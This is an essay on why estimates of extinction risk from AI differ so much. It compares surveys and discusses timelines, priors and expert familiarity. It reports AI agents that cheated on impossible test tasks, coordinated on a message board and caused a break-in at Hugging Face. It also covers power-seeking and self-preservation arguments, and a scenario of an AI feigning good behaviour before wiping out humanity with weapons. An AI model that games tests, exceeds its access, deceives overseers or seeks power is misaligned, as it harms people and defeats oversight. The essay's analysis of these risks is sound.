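| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% | As above |
| Sceptics in the 2023 experiment | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | 2450 (AI displaces humans as the main force) |
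| Worried participants in the 2023 experiment | April–May 2023 | Same | 2100 | 20% | 2045 (same) |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 2047 (every task) |
| AI safety specialists at the summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 2033 (over 90% of jobs) |
| Expert panel | April–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% | 2050 (non-physical work, if AGI comes this century) |

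Only rows with the same event and deadline can be compared directly. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts answered identical questions, and so did the two sides in the 2023 experiment. The tournament's experts and the panel's experts also forecast the same event, giving it 12% and 5%, though the organisers recruited them differently. The published researchers and the summit's specialists forecast nearly the same event, giving it 5% and 25%. The specialists' question included every cause, which should raise their answers, but its deadline was about 23 years earlier, which should lower them.

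The researchers and the panel both have a median of 5%, but they are estimating different things. The researchers' estimate includes a takeover that leaves everyone alive but powerless, but not a pandemic designed by AI that kills a billion people if humanity recovers. The panel's estimate includes the pandemic but not the takeover.

The arrival years are even harder to compare, because almost every group forecast a different milestone. The worried participants forecast 2045 for AI that has more power than humanity, while the panel forecast 2050 for AI that can do office work. If both groups had forecast the same milestone, their dates would probably differ by much more than five years.

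In March 2026, Metaculus users gave a mean probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points, according to Growiec and Prettner. That is close to the median of 3% among the tournament's AI experts, although a mean is usually higher than a median.

Individuals differ far more than groups do. In the tournament, the middle 90% of individual forecasts of AI extinction risk ranged from one in a million to 37%. A good explanation therefore has to account for disagreement among people who answered the same question at the same time.

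### What the question can explain

Some studies asked the same people about two events, which shows roughly how much an estimate depends on the event chosen. In the tournament, the AI experts' median was 4 times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost 6 times as high. In the 2023 experiment, the worried group's median for the death of more than 60% of humanity was 1.6 times its figure for existential catastrophe, and the sceptics' was 8 times theirs. Different definitions of doom might therefore fully explain a fivefold gap between two published figures, but they are unlikely to explain a 100-fold one.

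One person can give very different figures for this reason. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, quotes Geoffrey Hinton suggesting a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". It also quotes him saying in April 2024 that the risk "of the existential threat" was more than 50%. The second figure has no deadline, and an existential threat can include more than extinction, so he could have believed both. Anyone listing famous people's P(doom) has to choose between the two figures.

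Wording has a less predictable effect. A change in wording doubled the researchers' median estimate in AI Impacts' survey. But the public's estimate for AI fell 600,000-fold when the Forecasting Research Institute showed people examples of rare events and had them answer in odds.

When people give different answers to the same question, its wording could explain the difference only indirectly, if they turn the same vague feeling into different numbers. Two people who both think extinction is "very unlikely" might write 5% and 0.01% without disagreeing about AI. Asking each person for the same estimate twice, months apart and in different formats, would show how much of the spread arises this way.

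### How much timelines explain

In the February 2026 survey of AI safety specialists, expecting AGI sooner was only weakly associated with giving a higher estimate of the risk. The correlation between the year by which a person gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving and their risk estimate was −0.25. A straight-line relationship with the AGI date therefore accounts for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in risk estimates.

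Knowing when someone expects AGI would hardly help you guess their P(doom). The standard deviation of the risk estimates, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average, was 24.2 percentage points, and allowing for each person's expected AGI date would reduce it only to about 23.4.

With 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero, and even −0.48 would account for less than a quarter of the variation. A more serious limitation is that everyone's 50% year fell between 2027 and 2045. Timelines can't explain much of the variation in a group where nearly everyone has short ones, but they might explain more in a group that included people who expect AGI in 2150.

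Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had a wider mix of opinion, and 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement with this statement correlated at 0.33 with the view that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation in that view. The correlation probably exaggerates the effect of timelines, because the statement is also about whether AGI is worth worrying about.

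The expert panel measured the effect of faster progress more directly. Its median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That five-fold difference is large for a policymaker but small compared with the disagreement between individuals. The two sides in the 2023 experiment differed by a factor of about 170, equivalent to a little over three five-fold differences multiplied together. The range of the middle 90% of forecasts in the tournament is equivalent to eight. These comparisons are rough because the panel's question was about a less severe event.

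Timelines can explain a very low risk estimate if the person thinks AI capable of overpowering humanity is very unlikely to exist by the date in question. Someone who gives such AI only a 1% chance of existing by 2100 can't consistently put the risk of an AI takeover by then above 1%. Several sceptics in the 2023 experiment seem to have reasoned this way. But among people who put that chance at 30% or more, differences in timelines can directly cause only about a 3-fold difference in risk estimates, so any larger gap must also have other causes.

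### Beliefs about what happens after powerful AI arrives

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) calls the effect of AGI on society the most visible disagreement among AI experts. Estimates of the conditional risk depend most on beliefs about how hard alignment is, whether AI systems will seek power, whether people will respond to warnings, and how hard it is to kill everyone.

Together these beliefs could easily produce the whole range in the table. Suppose a catastrophe requires that alignment fails, that the misaligned systems seek power, that warnings don't lead to an adequate response, and that the damage reaches everyone. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, gets a conditional risk of 41%, while someone who thinks each is 20% likely gets 0.16%. These estimates differ by a factor of 256, even though neither person gave an extreme probability for any single step.

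The best argument for worrying about alignment is that developers can't choose a system's goals directly. They reward behaviour they like, and a system may learn to earn the reward without acquiring the aims they intended. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test in which 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Cheung recounts in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* that training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up communicating on an improvised message board, and the episode led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very likely have the wrong goals, and expect the result to be human extinction.

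The best argument against high risk estimates is that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Companies lose customers when their products disobey, so they have reason to correct the faults they find, and each generation of AI gives them practice before the next. AI might also do much of the alignment research itself. Specialists at the February 2026 summit, who were far more worried than most researchers, disagreed about whether relying on AI for this research was a real strategy or only a hope. The July incident provides some evidence for each side, because the agents did what nobody had asked them to do, but investigators could then work out in detail how it had happened.

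A misaligned system would be much less dangerous if it didn't seek power. The main reason to expect it to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and isn't switched off. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. The goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but each still has a reason to want control of everything.

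This argument works best for a system that always does whatever most advances a fixed goal, and future AI may not be like that. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers its own question with "nothing much". Animals fight to survive because evolution removed the ones that didn't, whereas companies keep the AI systems that customers find useful. A useful system might finish its task and stop, as most software does. But customers also want agents that keep going when something gets in their way, and persistence caused the trouble in July.

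Some people accept both dangers but expect society to get a warning and act on it. For this reason, several of the expert panel's forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Accidents have led to stricter rules for aircraft and medicines, and AI that can do limited damage will presumably come before AI that can do unlimited damage. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that uses AI to forecast disasters of many sizes, starting from a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds. People can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

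The contrary argument is that the most important failure would come without warning, because a system capable of taking over would have a reason to behave well until it was sure to succeed. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI waits until alignment appears to be solved, and by then the world has cures for most diseases and no poverty. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and warns that the answers will come too late. If several serious accidents happen and governments do little, that will count against the optimists, but a few years without serious accidents would fit either view.

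The same scenario describes in detail how everyone might die. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The scenario includes the drones because isolation protects remote survivors from a disease but not from an enemy that comes looking for them. Pinker's long sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) quotes this account at the start.

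Pinker has also argued that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. If so, even a superintelligent system couldn't be sure that an untested weapon would reach nearly everyone, and a failed attempt would alert the survivors. This is a good reason to think extinction less likely than a smaller catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement. In the tournament, the superforecasters and AI experts roughly agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would be to kill nearly everyone.

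Carlsmith's reviewers also differed most on alignment and on whether the damage would grow, which depends largely on how people respond. These two questions are probably the largest source of disagreement among people who expect powerful AI this century. No one has measured this directly across a large group, because the big surveys didn't ask for a probability at each step.

### Rare disasters and new kinds of agent

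People also start from different assumptions before they consider any of these arguments. Some begin with the rarity of extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field.

The fact that humans have never gone extinct doesn't justify putting the risk at zero. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. A standard rule for estimating the chance of such an event adds one to the number of times it has occurred and two to the number of opportunities, which gives 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03% per century. Someone who starts there and ends at 0.1% has already tripled their estimate because of AI.

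The other side argues that humans were the most capable agents on Earth for all 3,000 of those centuries, so their survival is weak evidence about a century in which they no longer are. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that countries keep the peace partly because each can hurt the others, and that humanity might have no comparable way to deter vastly more powerful AI systems.

This starting point depends on AI greatly surpassing people, which the two sides also dispute. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people and then to superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just short of human ability. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he adds that the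 models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, even without specific training in each skill.

Alexander has the stronger case on this point. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple reasoning failures, and they soon did. But a more capable system isn't necessarily hostile. According to Pinker, Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three, so even he thinks survival is more likely.

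Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why starting points matter so much:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{the danger is real})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{the danger is not real})}$$

Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried person at 20%. They then see the same evidence and agree that it is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

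| | Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | About 0.5% |
| Worried person | 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | About 56% |

Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. The worried person now thinks disaster is more likely than not, while the sceptic still thinks it very unlikely. The sceptic would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to pass 20%, since three would bring them only to about 11%. People who see a rival barely change their estimate after striking news may conclude that the rival is ignoring it, even though the rival has multiplied their odds of disaster by five.

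In practice, people also disagree about what the evidence means. In the 2023 experiment, a finding that AI could plan how to copy itself and avoid being switched off would have raised the sceptics' median risk from 0.1% to 1%, as if the finding were about ten times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. The worried group's median would have stayed at 25%, because its members drew conflicting conclusions from the finding.

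It is also easy to rely too much on starting points as an explanation, because any gap between two estimates can be explained by choosing the right pair. The sceptic's 0.1% and the worried person's 20% already reflect years of reading and experience. The difference in worldview that Rosenberg and colleagues proposed may be real, but we would still need to explain why one person finds the history of extinction more relevant while another focuses on the arrival of a new kind of agent.

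### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field tested a simpler explanation, that many experts have never come across the case for worrying. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

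Respondents fell into two loose clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These beliefs correspond closely to the disagreement about power-seeking. In the whole sample, 37% agreed that future systems will be tools without goals, 35% that people can always turn them off, and 51% that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge.

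Few respondents knew the technical vocabulary of AI safety. In the detailed results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's summary instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation. The link between timelines and risk among the summit's specialists was about as weak.

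Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That is possible, since a person who learns why a system might resist being switched off could become more worried. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Or a person's job could explain both. AI safety researchers need to know AI safety terms and mostly chose the work because they were concerned, so including even ten of them in a small sample would create some correlation between familiarity and worry.

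Some results fit poorly with the idea that knowledge causes concern. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the most basic concept on the list, was almost unrelated to thinking that others overstate the risks. Half the sample expected AI to develop self-preservation drives although most had never learned the term for the theory behind that prediction, so some people evidently knew the argument without knowing its name.

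Field also ran a small experiment that could separate cause from effect. Each participant read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about advanced technology and one news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed. The reading took less than five minutes, so this was a weak test. But the sceptics in the 2023 experiment hardly changed their views after weeks of study, which led the journalist Dylan Matthews to conclude that differences in access to information aren't the cause of the disagreement.

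AI Impacts' 2023 survey found a similar pattern in a far larger sample. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little (quoted in Shariatmadari, 2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*). Even if thinking about the question caused the whole difference, it would raise estimates by a factor of less than two.

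### How Timothy Gowers worked through the arguments

The mathematician Timothy Gowers was not especially worried about AI extinction risk at first, and until recently he worried more about climate change. In the summer of 2026 a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman later invited Gowers to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

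He had also been avoiding the question. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he would feel obliged to act, and he wondered how he could otherwise look his young grandson in the face. Avoidance like this is one reason for some low estimates, but it would be hard to detect in surveys. Worry may make people more likely to study AI risk, but some people may also stay unworried because they don't study it.

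Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The first consists of the objections that occur to people straight away, the second of the standard replies, the third of the replies to those, and so on. He realised that most of his own objections belonged to the first layer. In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, his main argument had been that AI couldn't want to kill people because it didn't want anything.

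He has since abandoned that argument. Cheung summarises his new position as a chain of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{doom})=P(W)\times P(K\mid W)\times P(A\mid K,W)$$

Here $W$ stands for AI having wants, $K$ for killing humanity being one of them, and $A$ for AI having the power to do it. Gowers now puts the probability of $W$ at "basically 100%". He says an AI has a want if its outward behaviour can reasonably be regarded as pursuing an aim, whether or not it has feelings, and he thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have shown conclusively that AI has wants in this sense.

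Changing one's mind about a single step can change P(doom) a lot. Someone who had given $W$ a 5% chance and then accepted Gowers's reasoning would raise their P(doom) 20-fold if they kept their estimates for the other two steps. But they might change those estimates too. A person who used to say that AI has no wants probably meant "wants" in a stronger sense. They could accept that AI pursues aims, as the agents in July pursued success on a test, while doubting that it would ever aim to kill anyone. Gowers's definition makes the first step nearly certain, but it moves much of the old doubt to the second.
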